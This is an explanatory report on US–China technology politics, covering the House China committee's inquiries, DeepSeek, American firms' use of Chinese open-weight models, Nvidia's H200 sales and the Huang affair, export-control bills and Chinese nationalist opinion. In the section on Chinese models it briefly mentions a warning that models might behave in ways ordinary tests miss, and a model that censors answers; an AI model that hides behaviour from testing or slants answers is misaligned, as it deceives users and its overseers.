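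The committee can change the law only by persuading others. Mondaq's *China Select Committee Offers Stakeholders Legislative Opportunities* pointed out that the committee's members also sit on committees that write bills, and that Gallagher chaired an Armed Services subcommittee that contributed to the NDAA.

In April 2026 the committee held a hearing on China's efforts to acquire American AI and published its own findings. One witness, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, urged Congress to act decisively. Later that month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would set up a process for deterring Chinese developers from copying American models. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who had succeeded Gallagher in 2024, was an original cosponsor, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports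 Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). The bill still needed the approval of both houses and the president.

### The Science and Technology Agreement

The committee's first major dispute over cooperation with China concerned the US–China Science and Technology Agreement, which Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. The agreement set general terms for joint research between government agencies, which then arranged their own projects. The two governments had usually renewed it every five years, and it was due to expire in August 2023.

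In June 2023, Gallagher and nine other Republicans wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, asking him to let the U.S.–China Science and Technology Agreement lapse. They argued that China could put the results of joint research to military use. Their most memorable example was a 2018 project in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched instrument balloons. They linked it to the Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States earlier in 2023. The comparison was easy for voters to grasp, but it did not show that the weather project had contributed to the surveillance balloon.

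Two Stanford physicists organised a letter in favour of renewal, which more than a thousand academics signed. They argued that cutting off Chinese scientists would harm American research. President Joe Biden's administration twice extended the agreement by six months while it negotiated new terms. The agreement lapsed in August 2024. After Trump won the presidential election, Moolenaar and other Republicans urged the administration to leave the matter to him, but American and Chinese officials signed a new five-year version on 13 December.

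The new text covered only basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing. It also added protections for researchers' safety and intellectual property, and required both sides to share data on equal terms. The agreement did not need a vote in Congress, so the committee could not block it.

It is unclear how much of the narrowing the committee caused. Biden had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before the committee existed, and excluding AI from the agreement was consistent with that policy. American officials also had their own complaints about China withholding scientific data. The letters probably did more to make it politically difficult to renew the old text unchanged. Limiting the agreement to basic research allowed the administration to answer the charge that it was helping China's armed forces, but could not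 satisfy members who wanted no agreement at all.

### Universities and defence research

The committee had more success with universities, which depend on federal money. In September 2024 it published *CCP on the Quad* with Republicans on the House education committee. Its staff had identified nearly 9,000 papers that researchers with Defense Department funding had written with Chinese co-authors. The investigation also examined joint institutes in China run by Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley. Although no new law required it, both universities said they were withdrawing, and in January 2025 the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, about three months after Moolenaar asked it to in a letter.

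A second report on defence-funded research, in September 2025, counted about 1,400 papers published over two years, more than half of which involved Chinese organisations with ties to the defence industry. Some 700 defence grants worth more than $2.5 billion supported the research. That figure is the total value of the grants, most of which may have paid for work with no Chinese involvement.

Counting papers is also a poor way to measure what China learned. Anyone can read a published paper, so what matters is what the Chinese partners gained from working on it. They may have gained a good deal, as Chinese rocket engineers did in 1996 by watching Western specialists test explanations for a failed launch. But a shared by-line could result from that kind of training or from a few emails about data.

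Moolenaar then proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with many Chinese institutions. The House included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but universities objected and negotiators left it out of the final text. The committee has continued to press agencies directly, and in May 2026 Moolenaar released a report on whether NASA was following research-security rules, according to the House Select Committee on China.

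### DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an AI model that performed almost as well as the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. That April, the committee's report *DeepSeek Unmasked* found that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China and that the model altered or suppressed answers on subjects sensitive to the CCP. It concluded that DeepSeek had probably trained the model by distillation, using the outputs of an American developer's model without permission. It also linked the company's progress to tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of which might have reached China in breach of export controls.

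The first two findings were easy to check. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored data in China, and any user could ask the model about Tiananmen Square. The other two findings relied more on American companies' accounts and outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware.

In December 2025, Congress used the NDAA to keep DeepSeek off Defense Department systems. An order made public in October 2026 did the same for civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The committee had helped make the case for these restrictions, but several states and federal agencies had banned the app before its report appeared, so officials would probably have acted against DeepSeek anyway.

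### American companies that use Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes their numerical settings so anyone can download, run and modify them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the report's title as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The report concerned technology moving from China to the United States, the reverse of a chip sale, and so extended the Select Committee's scrutiny to companies that were not supplying technology to China.

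Airbnb was running customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny, which reviewed parts of the report, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

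The committees' account of why companies chose these models was convincing. American models could cost up to thirty times as much per token, the small unit of text developers charge for, and companies could adapt the Chinese ones more freely. In the Lawfare article *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) noted that the committees had not worked out what companies spent on running open-weight models themselves. He also cited figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, showing that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of its American traffic in August 2026.

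Uren found the account of specific risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warned that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary tests would miss, but he thought this was true of any AI system. The clearest objection to DeepSeek's app, that it sent data to China, does not apply to a model that Airbnb runs on American servers.

The committees had firmer evidence about cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had decided five months earlier was too dangerous for general release. Mahmood had cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, so the gap in hacking ability may have been slightly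 smaller than usual. But attackers can download Zhipu's model whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen, so this danger is a reason to improve cyber defences and adds little to the case against using Chinese models for customer service.

The two chairmen made twelve recommendations. They wanted a national programme to build American open-weight models, which Uren strongly approved of. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that they also wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

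Cursor had already told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which was developing its own AI models, had bought Anysphere in August, so there may also have been commercial reasons. Reuters reported in *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* that the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped that disclosure would discourage companies from using them without angering industry or Beijing as much as new restrictions would.

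### Moolenaar's letter before the September summit

On 18 September 2026, a week before Trump met Xi, Moolenaar wrote to the president to warn against concessions. He urged Trump to tighten restrictions on technology and impose consequences on China for its alleged support for Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). Trump nevertheless agreed to a dialogue with China on AI.

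Moolenaar said in November that it was good for Trump to foster a relationship with Xi, but that Trump did not need a deal and that there were "real limits" to dialogue (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation*, 2026). Under Biden, Republicans on the committee had opposed even an agreement on basic research. Their milder tone towards Trump may reflect party loyalty, although talking about AI also gives away less than joint research does.

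Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Select Committee Democrats (2026) objected instead that he had not consulted Congress about a possible deal or made clear what he might give up. Ro Khanna of California had become the committee's senior Democrat in January.

### The case against the committee

When the House created the committee, some Democrats warned that it might encourage hostility towards Asian Americans. The same concern came up at its June 2026 hearing on economic espionage, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). John Yang, president of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress to "use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". He and others argued that broad measures against students, researchers and property owners of Chinese descent would make the country less secure.

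Some of Moolenaar's language supports the critics. In the CBS interview he said that "every Chinese national can be pressured by the Chinese Communist Party" to help its intelligence services. Chinese law does require citizens to assist state intelligence work, so the risk is real. But the statement applies to every Chinese student and engineer in the United States, whatever they have done.

The best-known evidence that scrutiny has discouraged research is a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, in which 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States. They answered before the committee existed and after several years of Justice Department prosecutions, so the committee cannot have caused those fears, though it could easily have added to them. A scientist who sees a university close a whole institute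 after a congressional letter has good reason to avoid Chinese co-authors, even on harmless projects, and research that never begins for this reason will not appear in any list of published papers.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, Khanna's predecessor, defended the committee's record when he announced in January 2026 that he was stepping down. According to IANS's *US Congressman Krishnamoorthi to step down from China panel role* (2026), he called it credible and bipartisan and said the country had to compete "without succumbing to fear or prejudice". The committee's minority can call its own witnesses, which gives critics such as Yang a way to be heard.

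The chairmen respond to the charge of weak evidence by arguing that waiting for proof can be expensive. After the House warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. This is a fair argument for acting early when a technology would be hard to replace. It is less persuasive for a chatbot, since a company can switch it to another model within months, and it does not justify presenting a suspicion as a finding.

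### After the 2026 midterms

The House must renew select committees in each new Congress. Democrats won control in the November 2026 elections and will write the rules the House adopts in January 2027. On 9 November Moolenaar urged them to keep the committee. He has said that Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats have nominated for Speaker, strongly supported it as minority leader. But The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that Democrats will consider select committees for their own priorities, such as affordability and corruption. As of 30 November, The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) had found no announcement of what the new rules would say.

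If Democrats let the committee lapse, other committees could continue much of its work. The Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees already share its inquiry into Nvidia, and Foreign Affairs can approve export-control bills. But the House would lose a staff that works only on China, so smaller partnerships with China would be more likely to escape notice. If Democrats keep the committee, its Democratic chairman could subpoena witnesses about any technology deal Trump makes with Xi.

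## Nvidia's chip sales to China, 2025–2026

In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful AI chip than those it could previously sell there. Congress had just dropped a measure that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. A year later, congressional leaders cleared three stricter measures for the annual defence bill.

### How the chips differ

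Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of linked chips, then use more chips to run the finished model for customers. Training speed depends mostly on how many calculations each chip can do per second. The speed of a finished model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Chip | Calculations per second (trillions, at 16-bit precision) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | US policy on sales to China in early 2026 |
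|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | Available with a licence |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | Licences considered case by case |
| B200, from the Blackwell generation | 2,250 | 8.0 | Banned |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within export limits that President Joe Biden's administration had set in 2023. The H200 does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the H20 but reads its memory only a fifth faster. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but fairly good for running them. By late 2026 Nvidia was also selling Vera Rubin chips, a generation newer than Blackwell.

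### From the H20 ban to the H200 approval

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. In July, after Huang met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. The deal divided Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

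Trump banned H20 sales to China and then allowed them, risking both an audience cost for reversing himself and a concession cost for conceding to an adversary. He also made it easy for critics to say he was selling exceptions to a security rule. But few H20s reached China afterwards, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them.

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump, then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. Most Republicans stayed quiet, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (2026).

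The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials would now consider each H200 application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, and buyers had to promise not to put the chips to military use. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collected its 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan for testing.

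Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House members that Commerce had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for edits. Teter then presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with American agencies, according to a House committee's summary of his testimony reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether Commerce accepted any edits. Governments often consult the companies they regulate, but these conditions were supposed to protect the United States from the customers Nvidia consulted.

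By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. The public learned of the approvals only in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Reuters later reported that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

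### Would the sales keep China dependent?

The administration argued that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to it. Much of the world's AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to another company's chips takes time and money. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to switch, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, earns less money to improve its own. If the US government blocks the sales, Huawei has the Chinese market largely to itself.

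Critics replied that Chinese developers were short of computing power and that the H200 would supply it, including to companies that work with the armed forces. The Chinese government had been trying to replace American chips for years, and Chinese companies could train models on Nvidia's chips until Huawei's were good enough. While chips were scarce, sales to China also left fewer for American companies to buy.

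The argument for dependence works only if Nvidia offers Chinese customers better chips than Huawei does, but better chips also do more to help Chinese developers catch up. Huang acknowledged the first point in December 2025, when he told reporters that China would not accept degraded chips and that the United States should offer the most competitive ones it could. The H20, a weaker chip, helped Chinese developers less but was also easier to replace.

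Huang also said that export restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. Even if that is true, China might have progressed faster with more chips. The H200 decision has produced little evidence either way, because few of the chips seem to have been delivered.

### Congress's attempts in 2025 and early 2026

In October 2025 the Senate passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act with the GAIN AI Act attached. The measure, championed by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

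The same week, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act. It would have barred the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing any chip more advanced than those already allowed, which then meant roughly the H20. Trump announced the H200 sales four days later.

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act did better, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Mast modelled it on congressional review of arms sales. Commerce would have to tell Congress about a proposed licence for advanced chips and wait 30 days, during which Congress could stop the sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. The president could veto the resolution, so in practice opponents would need two-thirds of each house. Even so, the administration would have to disclose large sales before they happened. Had such a rule been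 in force, Congress would have known about the 880,000 chips months earlier.

### The Huang affair

On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a businesswoman with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The two are not related. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether the company smuggled some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

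Nobody has publicly proved that Alice Huang was a spy, and the Chinese government calls the claim slander. Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* gives several reasons for caution. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. CNN reported that the available intelligence did not establish that she was a spy, and Singapore's government said it had investigated her, but not for espionage. *The Washington Post* reported that a memorandum by Secretary of State Marco Rubio described a CIA report's findings in stronger terms than the report itself did.

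In April 2025 the Trump administration required Nvidia to obtain a licence to export its H20 chip to China. It reversed course in July, and Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the chips would help China develop its AI capabilities. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, an arrangement that drew further criticism from members of Congress. In December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government receiving 25%. Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, condemned the decision as a threat to national security.

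Nvidia's shares were falling sharply, and Trump has acknowledged that the stock market was one of his reasons for wanting Huang back. Over the weekend of 21–22 November, Vice President JD Vance talked to Huang and worked with the board. The talks covered assurances that the government did not consider Huang a security threat and that he was not facing criminal charges, which might make it easier for directors to change their minds. The board reinstated him on 23 November, 11 days after he left. It said senior officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*. Also on 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations.

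What Trump knew matters more for the chip decisions. A US official and other sources told ABC News that intelligence officials had briefed him on the relationship in autumn 2025, before he approved the H200 sales. They said Rubio warned him again on 12 May 2026, shortly before Huang joined him on a state visit to China (ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall and comeback of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026)). If this is correct, Trump was in a similar position to Bill Clinton, who signed a satellite waiver for Loral in 1998 despite a warning about the criminal investigation. There is no public evidence that Alice Huang influenced Nvidia's lobbying or Trump's decision.

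Nvidia had also donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom about two months before the H200 approval, and Trump held millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reported that the White House denies any conflict of interest and says outside institutions manage his investments independently. As with the donations from Loral's chairman, opponents could make the licences look like a favour without proof of a bargain.

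### What Huang told Congress

House members questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and questioned Teter the next day. On 3 December Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, whose Republican members he had met in private exactly a year earlier.

He told the senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. But he insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He said Nvidia had tried to check Megaspeed's shipments until it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Teter then stopped sales to Megaspeed. Huang said he had not thought Alice Huang was a spy and had seen "no red flags" in the relationship. He had not reported the relationship to the board or the government.

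These answers matter legally because export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. According to lawmakers, Huang had described Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, but Teter testified that he was not in charge of it. Mast concluded that Nvidia's controls were probably those of a video game chip company, which is what Nvidia was when it started.

Republicans were as harsh as Democrats. Ricketts told Huang he did not believe a word Huang said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says Alice Huang sought job*. Democrats directed more of their criticism at Trump. Chris Van Hollen, who had led the fight over ZTE in 2018, said Huang's "cosy, backscratching" relationship with the president had compromised American security.

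The inquiries will continue after the hearing. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia about chip smuggling, but *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (KIOS, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said investigators do not see the company as a target. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December, and Lutnick is due to testify privately to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

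### Three bills in the defence package

Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, agreed to let three chip measures into the final NDAA shortly before he opened the hearing on 3 December. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that his was the last approval they needed, and her sources said the bills had changed very little in the final talks.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres |
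| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor stocks of them, so that they cannot be diverted to China |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then apply American controls to foreign companies |

As of 4 December, none of this was law. Negotiators had not released the text, both houses still had to pass the NDAA, and Trump had to sign it. Lau and colleagues described the revised ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act as permanent, while Eastland, writing three days later, put its minimum length at 18 months.

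The bill had changed a great deal since January. Mast's original version let the president license any chip unless Congress stopped him. A ban would stop sales of the most powerful chips until the law expired or Congress changed it, so inaction by Congress would now block those sales instead of allowing them. As Eastland describes it, though, the ban would not affect the H200 sales that had angered Congress in December 2025, because the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell.

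The MATCH Act may cost foreign companies more than the ban costs Nvidia. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. An earlier draft of the act would have barred ASML from servicing some of the machines it had already sold there, but the final version requires it to ask for American permission.

### Why the bills survived in 2026

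These measures predate the scandal. Banks had secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's NDAA by mid-July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing was already denouncing the move to include all three measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The first report about Alice Huang came more than three months later.

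Inclusion in the Senate's defence bill does little by itself to protect a measure. The Senate's text included the ZTE ban in 2018 and the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but negotiators removed both after the White House objected. This time the White House had helped to write one of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Mast revealed on 9 November that it had added the provisions on overseas data centres, and officials also gave technical advice on the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The administration had not endorsed any of the three bills, however, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying in mid-November that it already had all the powers it needed.

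Trump had less reason to object to a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China than to the GAIN AI Act in 2025. He had repeatedly said that China should not get those chips, so the ban would turn his own policy into law. The GAIN AI Act could have interfered with sales he was about to approve.

Nvidia also had less to lose. In August it said its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero. On 30 November it said it was open to supporting limits on exports to adversaries, and that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its software for locating chips. An industry group that included Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and perhaps impossible. The scandal must explain much of the timing, since Nvidia announced the change the day before Huang's first interview with Congress.

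The election's effect is harder to separate from the scandal's because Americans voted on 3 November, five days after the first report. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms themselves before January. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had promised to work to keep the chip provisions. However, Democrats had also supported restrictions in 2025, when the GAIN AI Act failed, and Republican leaders' positions changed more. In November Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable.

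The most likely explanation is that the scandal removed the opposition that had defeated the GAIN AI Act. Huang had been the most effective lobbyist against controls, and after November few members of either party would have wanted to explain why they had dropped a bill at Nvidia's request. But the scandal might not have been enough if Trump had still objected to what the bills did. Scott gave his approval before Huang spoke publicly to the committee, so the hearing cannot have decided the matter.

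Trump could still veto the NDAA. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks he would sign because he wants more defence spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted both men before news of Scott's approval came out, so Steinhauser's estimate is probably too low.

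### Did Trump or Nvidia pay?

The midterm results are weak evidence of how voters judged the chip sales. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so many of those polled were probably thinking about electricity bills or noise rather than exports to China. Huang did not admit the affair until after the election.

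Trump has suffered other political damage. Republican senators attacked a man he had just helped back into his job, and Democrats will soon have the power to subpoena his officials. He also weakened his position by defending Huang so openly. Critics could already blame him for a licensing policy, but after 22 November they could also ask why he had intervened for the person who gained most from it.

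Nvidia's losses were larger and more visible. On 20 November its shares fell nearly 14 per cent in a day, and its market value was about $2.7 trillion below its October peak. Export controls cannot account for most of that loss. Investors were also worried about an AI bubble and about losing Huang, and the shares jumped more than 25 per cent in early trading when he returned. The company now has a board committee on national security and export control, and will appoint a chief compliance officer.

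Sales to China were worth relatively little to Nvidia by then. The company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October, and had told investors to expect nothing more. If Trump signs the NDAA with the ban in it, he will be unable to offer Blackwell chips to Xi Jinping in a future negotiation, which he says he does not want to do anyway.

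## Nationalist opinion and technology deals in China

Any large technology deal between Trump and Xi also has to be acceptable in China. Xi faces no competitive elections, and China has no opposition party or independent press to attack him for giving too much away. Scholars disagree about whether Chinese leaders can still suffer serious political damage for conceding to a rival.

### How a leader without elections could be punished

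Protests against a foreign country can turn against the government at home. In 1919, students in Beijing demonstrated against the decision to give Germany's former rights in Shandong province to Japan. They also blamed Chinese officials who had dealt with Japan, and the government eventually dismissed three of them and refused to sign the peace treaty. The Communist Party traces its origins to that movement, so its leaders know this danger well.

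Rivals inside the party can use a concession against the person who made it. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji offered in Washington to open Chinese markets so that China could join the World Trade Organization. Clinton turned him down. American officials then published the offer, and Zhu's critics at home used it to accuse him of selling out the country. Zhu kept his job, and the two governments reached an agreement that November.

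Xi probably has less to fear from rivals than earlier leaders did, because he has purged many senior officials and in 2018 ended the two-term limit on the presidency. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates for autocracies like China cannot show whether this is true, because their data end five years before Xi took power.

The party also bases its claim to rule partly on having ended a century of humiliation by foreign powers and on restoring China's greatness. A leader who visibly gives way to the United States weakens that claim. Technology matters here because Xi has made technological self-reliance a national goal.

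Sceptics reply that the government decides how much of this anger becomes public. It can censor posts, detain organisers and tell newspapers what to print. According to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Chinese officials often stress that popular nationalism limits their room for compromise, even though the party has many ways to control opinion. They have an obvious reason to exaggerate this pressure, since doing so can help them in negotiations.

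### The protests of 1999 and the quiet of 2001

The two views are easier to reconcile if controlling protest is possible but politically damaging. Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) argued in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that foreign governments can therefore learn something from whether Chinese leaders allow a protest.

In an invented example, the United States offers China a weak apology after an incident. Chinese leaders would lose 3 points of support by accepting it if the streets are quiet, but 10 if thousands of protesters are demanding more. They would lose 6 points by rejecting it, because trade would suffer. They would therefore accept the apology if the streets were quiet and reject it during protests, so American officials have a reason to offer more once protests begin. The protests are a believable signal because protesters might turn against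 the leaders, and leaders who meant to accept the weak apology anyway would gain little by letting them gather.

Weiss compared two crises with the United States. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government called the bombing a mistake. The Chinese authorities let students protest outside American diplomatic buildings and provided buses.

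On 1 April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing there. Many Chinese people were angry again, but this time the authorities prevented street protests. They released the crew after 11 days, after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and about landing without permission.

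According to Weiss, the Chinese government's handling of protests affected how determined American officials thought China was. The protests in 1999 suggested that Chinese leaders could not easily accept small concessions, while the lack of protests in 2001 suggested that they wanted to protect the relationship with the United States.

But the crises differed in other ways. The 1999 bombing killed three people in a diplomatic building, while the 2001 collision killed one pilot in the air. In 2001 China was also holding 24 Americans, so it had less need for protests to strengthen its position. The comparison is stronger evidence that the government could contain anger when it wanted to than that the anger would have forced it to act. Few technology deals cause street protests, so a Chinese negotiator who cites public opinion in one usually has weaker evidence than negotiators had in 1999.

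### Which concessions Chinese respondents accept

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) tested whether Chinese leaders could make a retreat more acceptable. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, respondents read about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Quek and Johnston compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions with approval of a leader who backed down in one of five other ways.

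| How the leader backs down | Approval compared with simply conceding |
|---|---|
| Promises economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| Says that China is a peaceful nation | Higher |
| Cites the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher |
| Accepts mediation by the United Nations | Higher |
| Gives way to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

If the same is true of technology, Chinese leaders could accept limits on AI more easily as their own choice, or as part of a UN arrangement, than in exchange for an end to American export controls. But Quek and Johnston asked about military threats, and a ban on chip sales may not provoke the same reaction.

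Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, studied how people react when leaders talk tough and then do nothing. They ran two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented scenario, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Tomz's American respondents did. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing, which Weiss and Dafoe call bluster.

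Chinese leaders can therefore gain support by sounding tough, provided they do not say exactly what they will do. According to PoliSciData's summary of the study, they can also win approval for restraint by presenting it as a step towards future success or by recalling past injustice by foreign powers.

Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015 and found substantial disapproval of both empty threats and broken commitments. Respondents worried about damage to China's international reputation. Li and Chen also found that citizens can express their disapproval in several ways. These fall far short of the power to remove a leader.

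People in an authoritarian state may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey. Random assignment helps because fear that raises approval equally in every group does not change the difference between groups. But if nearly everyone claims to approve, there is little room for differences to appear, and the experiments will understate the penalty.

China's past behaviour suggests that public opinion does not rule out retreat under pressure. NBR's *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* notes that no Chinese foreign policy crisis has led to warfare since a clash with Vietnam in 1988, partly because China tends to back off when it meets strong resistance. However, leaders may have chosen crises they could leave without much political damage, or kept the public from recognising the retreat.

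### Is nationalism rising?

Alastair Iain Johnston, who worked with Quek and had earlier criticised the Cox Report, examined a survey of Beijing residents repeated between 1998 and 2015. Most of its measures of nationalism had fallen since about 2009, and older people were more nationalistic than the young. The survey covered only the capital and ended before the trade war, but its results contradict the common claim that increasingly nationalistic young people were pushing the government towards confrontation.

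Nationalism also does not always mean support for military force. In a survey reported in The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014), more than 57 per cent accepted a negotiated compromise over China's maritime disputes and about 61 per cent accepted UN arbitration. Only 41 per cent thought sending troops should be an option in the dispute over the islands that Japan controls and China claims.

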